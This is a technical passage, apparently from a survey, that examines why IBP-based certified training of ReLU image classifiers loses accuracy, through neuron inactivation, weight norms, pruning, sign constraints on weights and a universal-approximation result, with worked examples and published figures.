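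Some neurons also contribute very little. Before adding their stability penalty, Xiao and colleagues removed the ReLUs they judged unnecessary from an adversarially trained MNIST network. They replaced a neuron with a constant zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with a linear unit if it was off for fewer than 10%. Natural accuracy fell from 98.99% to 98.94% and adversarial accuracy from 95.38% to 95.12%. A network can thus lose its rarely used neurons and keep nearly all its accuracy, at least on a task as easy as MNIST. Xiao and colleagues removed such neurons from their CIFAR-10 networks too, but they give no accuracies from before the removal, so the effect on a harder task is unknown.

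A better test of the inactivation view would turn neurons back on without loosening the bounds. This is hard under IBP, because an active neuron with the interval [1, 5] adds width to every later bound, while an inactive one adds none. CROWN-IBP training comes closer, since its linear bounds are exact for both active and inactive neurons. In one setting, Shi and colleagues found that about 19% of the neurons in a CROWN-IBP network were active without any balance penalty, more than in their own improved IBP network. But in their 160-epoch experiments at 8/255, the best version of CROWN-IBP certified 33.07% of the images, while improved IBP certified 34.42%. CROWN-IBP returns to pure interval bounds at the end of the warm-up, which may have lowered its accuracy.

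## The view that certified training keeps weights too small

Training can also narrow interval bounds by making the weights smaller, since IBP multiplies interval radii by the absolute values of the weights at every layer. The output of a network with small weights can change only slowly with its input. A loss that keeps weights small might therefore stop a network from separating classes that differ in fine detail, even if all its neurons are on.

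### How interval widths grow with the weights

In the worked example, the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights added up to 2, so an input radius of 0.1 became 0.2. IBP multiplies the radius by this sum whenever all the inputs to a neuron have the same radius. A ReLU cannot widen an interval, but the next layer multiplies its width again, so growth compounds with depth.

Shi and colleagues calculated the average growth per layer before training starts. Suppose each neuron has n inputs, and the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative at any given size. Let Δ be the width of a neuron's interval before the ReLU and δ the width after it. Each neuron in layer i adds up n terms of the form |w|δ, so the average width is

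E(Δᵢ) = n E|W| E(δᵢ₋₁).

The ReLU halves the interval's width on average. Because the weights are symmetric about zero, an interval centred at c is as likely as its mirror image centred at −c, and the widths of the two after the ReLU add up to Δ. For example, [−1, 3] keeps a width of 3 and its mirror image [−3, 1] keeps a width of 1, which add up to the original width of 4. Replacing E(δᵢ₋₁) with half of E(Δᵢ₋₁) gives a growth factor of (n/2)E|W| per layer.

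Xavier initialisation is a standard way to choose starting weights for ordinary training. In the uniform version that Shi and colleagues used, the average absolute weight is 1/(2√n) for a neuron with n inputs, so the growth factor is √n/4. This is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per neuron and 45.25 for the first fully connected layer of CNN7, which has 32,768 inputs per neuron. Multiplying the factors for CNN7's second to sixth layers gives a total growth of about 117,000 in a network without batch normalisation.

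To prevent this, Shi and colleagues' IBP initialisation draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = √(2π)/n. The average absolute weight is then σ√(2/π) = 2/n, so the growth factor is exactly 1 for any n. In the large fully connected layer, the average absolute weight falls from about 0.0028 to 0.00006.

### Why smaller starting weights help so little

Smaller weights shrink the signal along with the intervals. For an unperturbed input, each layer multiplies the variance of the neurons' inputs by (n/2)Var(W), which is π/n under IBP initialisation. A layer with 576 inputs therefore reduces the standard deviation to 7.4% of its previous value and leaves the interval width unchanged. Relative to the signal, the intervals still widen 13.5-fold, compared with 14.7-fold under Xavier initialisation. Almost all of the improvement over Xavier initialisation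 is a change of scale, which does not make images easier to tell apart.

Batch normalisation also counteracts the new scale, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a constant leaves its normalised intervals essentially unchanged. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken the effect of their initialisation. They measured the logarithm of the ratio of the interval width at the last layer to the width at the input. In the first epoch it was 11.56 with their initialisation and 16.29 without, but within five epochs the values were 11.24 and 11.90.

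These measurements fit the accuracy results in the previous section, where adding the initialisation alone brought no clear gain. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker signal may even harm the early warm-up, when the radius is small and training is close to ordinary. Larger starting weights also seem to do some harm. With Kaiming initialisation, whose growth factor is about 2.45 times Xavier's in the uniform version, plain IBP certified 31.93% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 instead of 32.99%.

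### The weight-norm experiment of 2019

Zhang and colleagues reported evidence of shrinking weights in the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP. They trained a small four-layer network on MNIST, raising ε steadily from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs, and tracked the ℓ∞-induced norm of the second convolutional layer. This norm is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in the layer, so it is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply an interval radius.

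Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with an earlier method by Wong and colleagues, which uses linear relaxations similar to CROWN's throughout training. They measured verified error, the share of images not certified. Under the earlier method, the norm did not increase, and from about ε = 0.2 it fell slightly while the verified error began to climb. Under CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the verified error did not rise much as ε reached 0.3. Zhang and colleagues say the rising error is "possibly" due to a lack of capacity, and they conjecture that linear relaxations over-regularise the network, especially at larger radii.

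The experiment gives little support to the same claim about IBP. On MNIST, CROWN-IBP gradually replaces its linear bounds with interval bounds, so the norm kept growing while the loss depended increasingly on intervals. Published accuracies also suggest that any over-regularisation by linear relaxations depends on the radius. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Wong and colleagues' method reached at best 56.9% certified accuracy, compared with 93.0% for CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where CROWN-IBP kept its linear bounds throughout training, both methods reached about 54% and plain IBP reached 44.8%.

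The norm of a single layer is also hard to interpret because it can change without affecting what the network computes. For example, since ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z), doubling a layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's function and output bounds unchanged.

### When a bound-based loss favours smaller weights

A simplified calculation, offered here as an illustration, shows how small weights could be a symptom of poor certification rather than its cause. Take two classes and an output layer without biases. Let m be the centre of the interval for the margin and r its radius. Multiplying the output weights by s multiplies both m and r by s, so the IBP loss becomes

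ln(1 + exp(−s(m − r))).

If m is greater than r, IBP certifies the image and larger weights lower the loss. If m is less than r, shrinking the weights lowers the loss towards ln 2 (about 0.693), its value when every output is zero.

For example, a worst-case margin of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.744. Doubling the output weights raises it to 0.798, and halving them lowers it to 0.718. With a worst-case margin of 0.5, doubling the weights lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.313.

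The output layer's weights can shrink without reducing accuracy, because rescaling them does not change the predictions. It does not change which images are certified either, since s does not affect the sign of m − r. In the 2019 experiment, the larger radius may have left more images that the linear bounds could not certify, and the loss may then have favoured smaller weights. The calculation cannot confirm this, because Zhang and colleagues measured an inner layer, where rescaling the weights can change the function if there are biases.

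Accuracy can suffer when training shrinks some weights more than others. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) show in *Certified Training*, which introduced SABR, that the loss on an uncertified image is roughly the radius r minus the margin m for the worst rival class. Lowering r therefore helps about as much as raising m by the same amount. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 to the margin and 0.3 to the radius. Setting its outgoing weight to zero improves the bound by 0.1, even though the feature helps to classify the unperturbed image. An overall norm would not show which useful features a network had lost in this way. Propagation tightness, the measure used by Mao and colleagues, would not show that the whole output had shrunk, because rescaling multiplies the true and IBP radii by the same factor.

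### Norms measured layer by layer

Müller and colleagues measured the weights of CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, SABR and IBP at 2/255. The table gives the sum of the absolute incoming weights, averaged over the neurons in each layer. They merged batch normalisation into the preceding weights, so these figures include its rescaling.

| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
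| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Fully connected 1 | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
| Fully connected 2 | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |

Compared with PGD training, IBP training made the weights much smaller in the first two layers but larger in four of the other five. In the fifth convolution, the largest sum for any one neuron is 272.52 under IBP and 61.31 under PGD. The IBP loss therefore does not keep all the weights small.

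Multiplying the averages across all seven layers cancels any shift of scale between layers. The product for the IBP network is about 18 times smaller than for the PGD network, which fits the view that certified training reduces weights overall. But the product for SABR is about 115 times smaller than for IBP, even though SABR's natural accuracy at this radius was 10.4 points higher than IBP's in CTBENCH. If small weights were the main cause of lost accuracy, SABR should be less accurate than IBP.

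The comparison is rough because SABR's training also penalises the absolute weights, which may have shrunk them further. The product also ignores the ReLUs. Müller and colleagues show that when intervals are very narrow, a ReLU layer multiplies their average width by the fraction of its neurons that are active. The factor of one half applies to symmetric intervals, as at initialisation. A network with few active neurons can therefore have narrow bounds despite large weights in its later layers, which may be why the IBP network's later weights are so large.

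Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training increases weight sparsity, the share of weights at or near zero. But adversarial training does not use output bounds, and comparable measurements for IBP-trained networks appear to be missing.

### L1 penalties and pruning

An L1 penalty adds the sum of all absolute weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. It shrinks the same absolute values that widen the intervals, so if IBP had already made the weights too small, the penalty should reduce accuracy. In CTBENCH, where the penalty also limits overfitting, Mao and colleagues trained IBP networks with several penalty strengths. The table gives natural / certified accuracy in per cent. TinyImageNet is a harder dataset with 200 classes.

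| Setting | No penalty | Weakest penalty tested | Strongest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92 / 98.21 | 98.84 / 98.22 | 98.85 / 98.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52 / 93.56 | 98.54 / 93.82 | 98.40 / 93.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.81 / 55.45 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 65.41 / 54.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.31 / 34.36 | only one tested |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.68 / 19.04 | 26.26 / 19.82 | 26.77 / 19.82 |

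On CIFAR-10, the results partly fit the view. A strong penalty at 2/255 lowers natural accuracy by 2.4 points, and even a weak one at 8/255 lowers certified accuracy by 0.9 points. On TinyImageNet, however, the penalty improves both measures, although IBP certifies fewer than a fifth of the images there. Batch normalisation complicates the test because shrinking the weights before a normalised layer lowers the penalty with almost no effect on the network's outputs. The penalty therefore mainly affects the output layer and the relative sizes of the other weights.

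Pruning goes further by setting selected weights to zero. Xiao and colleagues combined it with an L1 penalty on adversarially trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Without either, a complete verifier certified 19% of the first 100 test images within an hour each. With the penalty, it certified 82.17% of the full test set within two minutes per image, and removing small weights raised this to 89.13%. Natural accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%. On this easy task, the network could lose many weights with little loss of accuracy, and much of the gain came from giving the verifier a simpler problem. Li and Wang (2022) also found in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* that pruning generally improves certified robustness under complete verification, which they attribute to more stable neurons.

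Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, study surrogates, which are networks that replace a computationally demanding model in an optimisation problem. They state that pruning any set of weights (setting them to zero while keeping the others fixed) never widens an IBP interval in any layer, before or after the ReLU.

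That claim is too broad, because pruning a negative weight can switch a neuron on and widen later bounds. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ − 2x₂ and both inputs lie in [0.9, 1.1]. The result lies in [−1.3, −0.7], so the neuron is inactive and its output interval has zero width. Removing the weight of −2 leaves x₁, which makes the neuron active and gives its output interval a width of 0.2.

The claim holds if every interval entering a layer contains zero, because removing a weight can then only raise the lower end of the next interval and lower its upper end. Surrogates with wide input ranges are likely to come close to this condition, since few of their neurons are always active. Certified classifiers have small input boxes and some active neurons, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Lastruccio and colleagues note that retraining after pruning can widen the bounds again, although in their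 experiments the bounds generally stayed narrower.

Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, instead penalises the interval widths of the hidden neurons. Unlike an L1 penalty, a width penalty does not act on weights that add no width to later intervals, such as those leaving an inactive neuron. Tsay's penalties, which also target unstable neurons and the looseness of a linear relaxation, cut the time to solve surrogate problems by up to four orders of magnitude while accuracy remained competitive. In a certified classifier, however, a width penalty would again favour switching neurons off.

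## The view that tight bounds restrict the signs of the weights

IBP adds up the absolute values of the weights, so its bounds are exact only if no positive and negative contributions from the same input cancel. This limits the combinations of signs a network can use. In a 2023 analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues argue that this limit is a strong regulariser, making it harder for the network to fit the data closely, and that it explains why certified training lowers accuracy.

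Their proofs concern deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn and have no ReLUs or biases. Such a network computes a single linear function however many layers it has. IBP still computes bounds one layer at a time, so they can be loose.

### The smallest box and the IBP box

Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of a two-layer linear network, and let every input coordinate vary by up to ε. The IBP box and the smallest box that contains all the outputs have the same centre, but their radii differ:

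smallest box: |W₂W₁|ε

IBP box: |W₂||W₁|ε

In these formulas, ε is a vector whose entries all equal ε. The first formula takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices, when contributions of opposite sign have already cancelled, whereas the second takes them before multiplying. The network's global tightness, τ, is the first radius divided by the second.

For example, let W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] and W₂ = [1, 1]. The hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum, 2x₁. The product W₂W₁ is [2, 0], so the smallest box has radius 2ε. The product of the absolute values is [2, 2], so the IBP box has radius 4ε and τ is 0.5. The IBP box is larger because x₂ reaches the output through both hidden neurons, with strengths of 1 and −1, which cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values.

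The next table shows what happens when one weight in W₁ changes sign and W₂ stays the same.

| Hidden neurons | Output | Smallest radius | IBP radius | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ | 2ε | 4ε | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 4ε | 4ε | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 4ε | 4ε | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0 | 4ε | 0 |

Changing the weight of −1 to 1 makes the bounds exact, but the network no longer computes 2x₁. Its output now depends on x₂, and no hidden neuron computes the difference x₁ − x₂.

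The IBP radius is 4ε in every row because signs do not affect it. Tightness rose in the second row only because the true range doubled, so a higher τ does not by itself make a network more robust. However, a network with agreeing signs does produce a larger output for the same IBP radius. At the input (1, 1), the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 4, both with a radius of 4ε. The certified margin is the centre of an interval minus its radius, so the larger output gives a larger margin, which indirectly pushes IBP training towards paths that agree.

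### When interval bounds are exact

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP gives the smallest possible output box for every input box. In a two-layer linear network, the path from input j to output i through hidden neuron k has strength W₂[i,k] × W₁[k,j]. They prove that such a network is propagation invariant if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have strengths of opposite sign. This follows because |a + b| equals |a| + |b| unless a and b have opposite signs.

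The condition becomes stricter with depth because the number of paths multiplies. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 10,000 paths between each input and each output, and all of them must have the same sign.

Non-negative weights satisfy the condition, since every path then has a strength of zero or more. But they are not necessary. In the third row of the table, both neurons have a negative weight on x₂, so the two paths from x₂ agree in sign. Still, if no weight is zero, allowing negative weights adds little variety. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron leaves a linear network's function unchanged. One can turn any propagation-invariant two-layer network without zero weights into a non-negative one by reversing some hidden neurons in this way, and also the signs of some inputs and outputs.

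The same fact limits the signs in the product matrix W₂W₁, which describes how each input affects each output. Suppose a hidden neuron has non-zero weights to two inputs and two outputs. The product of the strengths of its four paths contains each of these four weights twice, so it is a positive square. In a propagation-invariant network, each path has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the product matrix. If those four entries are non-zero, an even number of them must therefore be negative, so any three of the signs determine the fourth.

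Mao and colleagues repeat this argument block by block to show that the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. In a matrix with d rows and d columns, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 of the 100 signs are free, which reduces the number of possible sign patterns from about 10³⁰ to about 524,000. By the same reasoning, a linear classifier with CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values and ten logits has 3,081 free signs out of 30,720.

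Every row of the product matrix then has either the same signs as the first row or the opposite signs. If one pixel raises the first logit and another lowers it, the two pixels must also move every other logit in opposite directions.

### Zero weights and the sign rule

The counting result assumes that every weight is non-zero. If some weights are zero, a network can be propagation invariant even when its product matrix has a single negative entry. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues give [[1, 2], [−3, 4]] as a product matrix that rules out propagation invariance, because one of its four entries is negative. However, if W₁ is the identity matrix, which copies each input to its own hidden neuron, and W₂ is the matrix on the poster, each input reaches each output along a single path. Nothing can cancel, so the smallest box and the IBP box both have radii of 3ε and 7ε.

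This construction works for any linear function if the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, so a linear network of that width can compute any linear function and still obey the sign rule. The rule limits only which functions the network can compute while its neurons combine inputs and share their results among outputs. In a narrow hidden layer, neurons have to be shared, so the rule can exclude some functions.

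Removing weights can also make bounds exact without changing the network's output. In the first example, setting both weights on x₂ to zero removes two paths that cancelled each other. Both hidden neurons then compute x₁, the output is still 2x₁, the IBP radius falls from 4ε to 2ε, and τ rises to 1. The IBP loss favours this change directly because it narrows the interval, whereas reversing a sign does not. Higher tightness after training may therefore mean that the network has lost redundant paths, useful combinations of signs, or both.

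A linear network loses nothing when a layer only copies its inputs. But a ReLU network computes nonlinear functions of several inputs by combining them before applying a ReLU, so layers that only copied their inputs would waste much of the network's depth.

### Exact logits do not give exact margins

Certification depends on the differences between logits, and IBP bounds these more tightly if the last weight matrix includes the subtraction. Mao and colleagues prove that the smallest box around the logit differences is enough to decide exactly whether a prediction is robust. However, subtracting one row of weights from another can produce weights with opposite signs even when all the original weights are positive.

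Let W₁ = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] and W₂ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The logits are 4x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ + 4x₂, and IBP gives the exact radius of 9ε for each. The margin is the first logit minus the second, −x₁ + x₂, which has a true radius of 2ε. Merging this subtraction into the last layer gives it weights of 1 and −1. Each hidden neuron has a radius of 3ε, so IBP gives the margin a radius of 6ε. The margin's tightness is only one third, although all the weights in W₁ and W₂ are positive.

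Requiring exact bounds on the margins between all pairs of classes is even more restrictive. In a two-layer linear network where every weight is nonzero and each neuron's outgoing weights all differ, the invariance condition forces the outgoing weights of every hidden neuron to order the classes in the same way or in exactly the reverse order. If one neuron's outgoing weight is largest for cats, then dogs, then ships, another neuron's weights may have the reverse order, but no neuron's weight can be largest for dogs. It would be hard for a classifier with many classes to work well under this constraint unless it used separate neurons for different inputs.

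### Local tightness in ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, finding the smallest output box is generally infeasible, and tightness varies from one input to another. Mao and colleagues therefore define a local version. Around almost any input there is a box so small that no neuron changes state inside it. The network is linear there, and its inactive neurons contribute nothing. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active at the input and a 0 for each inactive one. With two layers of weights, the local tightness of each output is

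τ = (|W₂DW₁|**1**) / (|W₂|D|W₁|**1**),

where **1** is a vector of ones and the division applies to each output separately. Deeper networks have a matrix like D after every hidden layer. The numerator is the rate at which the smallest box grows as ε rises from zero, and the denominator is the rate for the IBP box.

We can compare local tightness with actual tightness in the three-neuron network from the first worked example. At the input (0.6, 0.4), z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 are positive and z₃ is negative. The margin is h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃ − 0.3, which changes by −1 per unit of x₁ and by 3 per unit of x₂, so the smallest box grows at a rate of 4. The IBP box grows at 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, so the local tightness is 4/6, or about 0.667. This equals the actual tightness for any ε below 0.05. At ε = 0.1, z₂ is unstable and the actual tightness is 0.7, so the local value is about 5% too low.

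Mao and colleagues checked the approximation on small three-layer convolutional networks, using mixed-integer linear programming to calculate the smallest boxes exactly. For MNIST networks trained with PGD or IBP at ε = 0.05, the average relative error stayed below 0.5% up to the training radius and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 0.005, the error stayed below 0.3% with PGD training, but with IBP training the local measure overestimated tightness by about 1.2%.

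These errors are small, but the CIFAR-10 check stopped at ε = 0.01. The paper describes this as larger than 8/255, but 8/255 is about 0.031, so the check covers the smaller standard radius, 2/255, but not the larger one. The approximation probably remains good for IBP-trained networks, because they have so few unstable neurons, but this is less certain for adversarially trained networks.

### Tightness before training

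A network with random weights is far from propagation invariant because about half the paths between any input and output oppose the other half. Suppose the weights of a two-layer linear network come from normal distributions with mean zero, and the hidden layer has n neurons. IBP adds up the absolute strengths of n paths, so its radius grows in proportion to n. The true radius depends on the sum of n random positive and negative numbers, which typically grows only as √n. Dividing the average true radius by the average IBP radius, Mao and colleagues obtain

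τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Tightness is 0.785 with two hidden neurons, about 0.125 with 100 and about 0.056 with 500, which is roughly the size of CNN7's last hidden layer.

Tightness falls exponentially with depth. If a network has L layers and its narrowest hidden layer has n neurons, its tightness at initialisation is at most τ(n) raised to the power of L/2 rounded down. For seven layers and a minimum width of 500, this upper limit is 0.056³, or about 0.00018.

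Rescaling the weights does not change tightness, so the initialisation of Shi and colleagues cannot make the bounds tighter relative to the true range. Mao and colleagues confirmed this on untrained networks with that initialisation. The IBP loss stayed almost constant as width increased and fell slightly as depth increased, while tightness dropped by orders of magnitude.

The result carries over to a wide two-layer ReLU network, except that local tightness is √2 times that of the linear network. At initialisation, about half the hidden neurons are active at any input, which halves the IBP radius but divides the true radius by only √2. Mao and colleagues simulated two-layer networks on MNIST and found ratios of 1.417 for fully connected layers and 1.423 for convolutional ones, compared with a theoretical value of 1.414.

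Tightness also gives a measure of sign conflict. A path from an input to an output is opposing if its sign differs from that of the input's total effect on the output. In a linear network, opposing paths account for (1 − τ)/2 of the total absolute path strength. Their share is 47% when τ = 0.056, 25% when τ = 0.5, and 1% when τ = 0.98.

### The theorem that IBP training raises tightness

Mao and colleagues also set out to prove that IBP training moves a linear network towards agreement. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary training loss. Their theorem states that, under certain assumptions,

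⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss. The inequality therefore means that the part of the loss that IBP adds to ordinary training never pushes tightness down, to a first approximation, and usually pushes it up.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the true and IBP growth factors of each input–output pair. For two layers, the true factor is the pair's entry in |W₂W₁|, and the IBP factor is its entry in |W₂||W₁|. First, the ratio of the two factors must be the same for every pair, so that a single τ describes the whole network. Second, the true factor must be less sensitive to the weights than the IBP factor, with a relative gradient at most half as long.

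The published proof also treated the loss's sensitivity to interval widths as fixed, although this sensitivity changes with the weights. A 2026 revision by Mao and colleagues accounts for the change but needs more specific assumptions, namely that the loss is cross-entropy and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. It replaces the limit of one half with one that depends on M, the largest sum of true growth factors for any output. A limit of 1/(1 + 4M) is sufficient, which is one ninth when M is 2.

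Both assumptions are much more restrictive than they look. The first assumption fails in the first example, where the ratio is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. At random initialisation, it holds only on average. In a wide two-layer linear network, the ratio for individual pairs has a standard deviation of about three quarters of its mean.

Even if all the ratios are equal at one point, the proof requires them to stay equal as the weights change. In a two-layer linear network with independent weights, each first-layer weight affects paths from only one input, and each second-layer weight affects paths to only one output. With several inputs and outputs, changing one weight leaves the ratios for some input-output pairs unchanged, so all the ratios can stay equal only if none of them changes. In that case ∇τ is zero, and the theorem reduces to 0 ≤ 0. Convolutional layers might avoid this problem because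 they use each weight in many places.

The second assumption fails in two-layer networks even with one input and one output, where the first always holds. Suppose the two hidden neurons have incoming weights of 3 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. The true growth factor is 3 − 1 = 2 and the IBP factor is 3 + 1 = 4. Raising the weight of 3 to 3.1 adds 0.1 to both factors, which is 5% of the true factor but only 2.5% of the IBP factor. The true factor is twice as sensitive as the IBP factor, but the theorem requires it to be at most half as sensitive.

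The same is true of any two-layer network with independent weights. A small change to any weight changes both factors by the same absolute amount, so in relative terms the true factor is 1/τ times as sensitive as the IBP factor. Since τ is never greater than 1, no network of this kind satisfies the assumption, and the networks with the loosest bounds are furthest from satisfying it. Deeper networks can satisfy it, because paths that pass through the same weight may cancel later on.

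Mao and colleagues report that they have formalised all their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Such a check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that networks of practical interest meet those assumptions.

A simpler argument that does not rely on the theorem explains why tightness might rise. In the example with path strengths of 3 and −1, a network with strengths of 2 and 0 computes the same function and has an IBP growth factor of 2 instead of 4. Training that preserves the fit while narrowing the intervals should therefore weaken opposing paths. Narrowing the intervals alone, however, can lower tightness. A gradient step of size 0.1 that only reduces the IBP growth factor weakens the larger path more, giving strengths of 2.03 and −0.81, and tightness falls from 0.5 to 0.43.

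### From linear networks to trained classifiers

Experiments support the theorem's conclusion better than the proof does. Mao and colleagues found that tightness rises with the radius used in IBP training and reaches 0.98 in a three-layer CIFAR-10 network, while PGD training barely changes it. Switching off neurons cannot explain values this high. If only 50 of a layer's 500 neurons were active and the remaining weights still had random signs, the two-layer formula would give a tightness of about 0.18. So either the signs of the active paths mostly agree, or a few strong paths outweigh the others.

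The second possibility matters because the sign-counting result holds only for exact invariance and can fail for networks very close to it. Let W₁ = [[1, 0.01], [0.01, 1]] and W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. No weight is zero, and the product matrix is [[1.01, 1.01], [0.99, −0.99]]. Propagation invariance forbids having one negative entry out of four, yet the first output has a tightness of 1 and the second 0.98. A network can therefore be almost propagation invariant and still use any combination of signs, provided the weights that cause conflict are small.

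Trained classifiers could have tight bounds without all their signs agreeing. In a convolutional layer, each neuron connects only to a small patch of the image, so many pairs of inputs and outputs share no neuron until later layers. Training can also shrink other weights towards zero. Published tightness figures do not distinguish a network whose signs agree from one whose conflicting weights are tiny, though the two could lose quite different amounts of capacity. Measuring the signs and sizes of individual paths in IBP-trained networks would tell them apart.

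ReLUs also let a network avoid the sign rule, because the condition for exact bounds in a small box applies only to paths that are active at the same input. Suppose the hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is their sum, |x₁ − x₂|. The paths would cancel completely without the ReLUs, making τ zero. But only one neuron is active at any input where x₁ and x₂ differ, so the local tightness there is 1. The bounds become loose only near x₁ = x₂, where both neurons are unstable. In a box centred at a point where x₁ = x₂, the true output ranges from 0 to 2ε, but IBP gives bounds of 0 and 4ε.

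Inactive neurons may therefore help a network keep conflicting features. If different images activate different sets of neurons, each set can have its own sign pattern without loosening the bounds for the others.

If all paths from a pixel to a logit had the same sign, including paths that are never active together, a ReLU network would be severely restricted. The pixel's effect on the logit is the sum of the active paths, so raising the pixel could never lower the logit at one input and raise it at another. Such a network could not compute |x₁ − x₂|, and it would have difficulty classifying images in which a bright pixel is evidence for a class on one background and evidence against it on another. Local tightness does not require this much agreement, so we cannot conclude from it that trained networks are limited in this way.

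Only the local result is certain to transfer to ReLU networks. Within a box where no neuron changes state, opposing active paths loosen IBP bounds, and exact bounds require those paths to agree in sign. The claim that this requirement causes the accuracy shortfall is an extrapolation. IBP training at larger radii increases tightness and lowers natural accuracy, but a larger radius also makes the robustness task harder and switches off more neurons, and either of these could lower accuracy.

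Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that gradient descent on the IBP loss can fit the training data completely for two-layer ReLU networks with random initial weights and a logistic loss. If the network is wide enough and the radius small enough, training reaches zero robust training error with high probability. Random networks of that width start with very loose bounds, so IBP training in this setting leaves enough capacity for a complete fit despite the sign conflicts present at the start. The proof does not cover accuracy on new images or radii too large for its assumptions.

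## The view that interval bounds limit which functions a network can represent

Sign conflicts loosen the interval bounds of a particular set of weights, but other weights might compute the same function without those conflicts. If no ReLU network could both classify accurately and have interval bounds tight enough to prove it, better optimisation would never close the accuracy gap. If such networks exist, the gap must come from the limited size of the networks people train or from the training itself.

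### Networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, there are ReLU networks whose interval bounds closely match the function's range. More precisely, for any such function f and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box B in the region contain [l + δ, u − δ] and lie inside [l − δ, u + δ], where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f over B. Since a box can be a single point, the network also approximates f to within δ.

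To apply this to a classifier, let f give each class's lead, meaning its logit minus the largest other logit. If the classifier is right everywhere in an image's perturbation box, the correct class's lead stays above some positive number there, and every other lead stays below the negative of that number. If the network from the theorem approximates these leads closely enough, its interval bounds prove the prediction. So for any trained network and any finite test set, there is a second network that is equally accurate and that IBP can certify wherever a complete verifier could certify the first. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find this second network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed. The theorem does not show which of these two rival explanations of the accuracy shortfall is correct.

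The proof relies on the fact that networks computing the same function can have different interval bounds. Consider a function that falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. One network computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). On the box [0, 2], IBP treats the two ReLUs as independent and gives [−1, 2]. Another network computes it as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), and IBP gives the exact range, [0, 1], because the outer ReLU sets negative values to 0.

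Baader and colleagues use this kind of clipping throughout their construction. They cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build one small network per slice, which outputs 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it. They then multiply the sum of these outputs by δ/2 and add the minimum of f to get an approximation of f.

Each slice network consists of "bumps" on a grid fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring points. A bump outputs 1 on a chosen grid-aligned box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. The slice network has a bump for every grid-aligned box on which f stays above the slice, and it clips the sum of the bumps at 1.

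Suppose IBP propagates an input box B. If f is well above the slice on all of B, a single bump equals exactly 1 on all of B. The other bumps cannot be negative, so the clipped sum is exactly 1. If f is well below the slice on all of B, every bump is exactly 0. If f crosses the whole slice within B, the bounds are [0, 1], which is correct. Only the few slices near the minimum and maximum of f on B can add error.

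The construction needs bumps for large boxes as well as for single grid cells. If it had only single-cell bumps and B overlapped two cells, each cell's bump would be 0 somewhere in B, and IBP would combine the two zeros even though no input produces both. With two grid cells per pixel value, each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values has three possible intervals, so one slice could need up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, bumps. Each bump also takes the minimum of 6,144 quantities, which requires about 30,000 ReLUs and, by the paper's count, 15 layers. A different construction might need far fewer neurons, and Baader and colleagues leave the necessary size as an open question.

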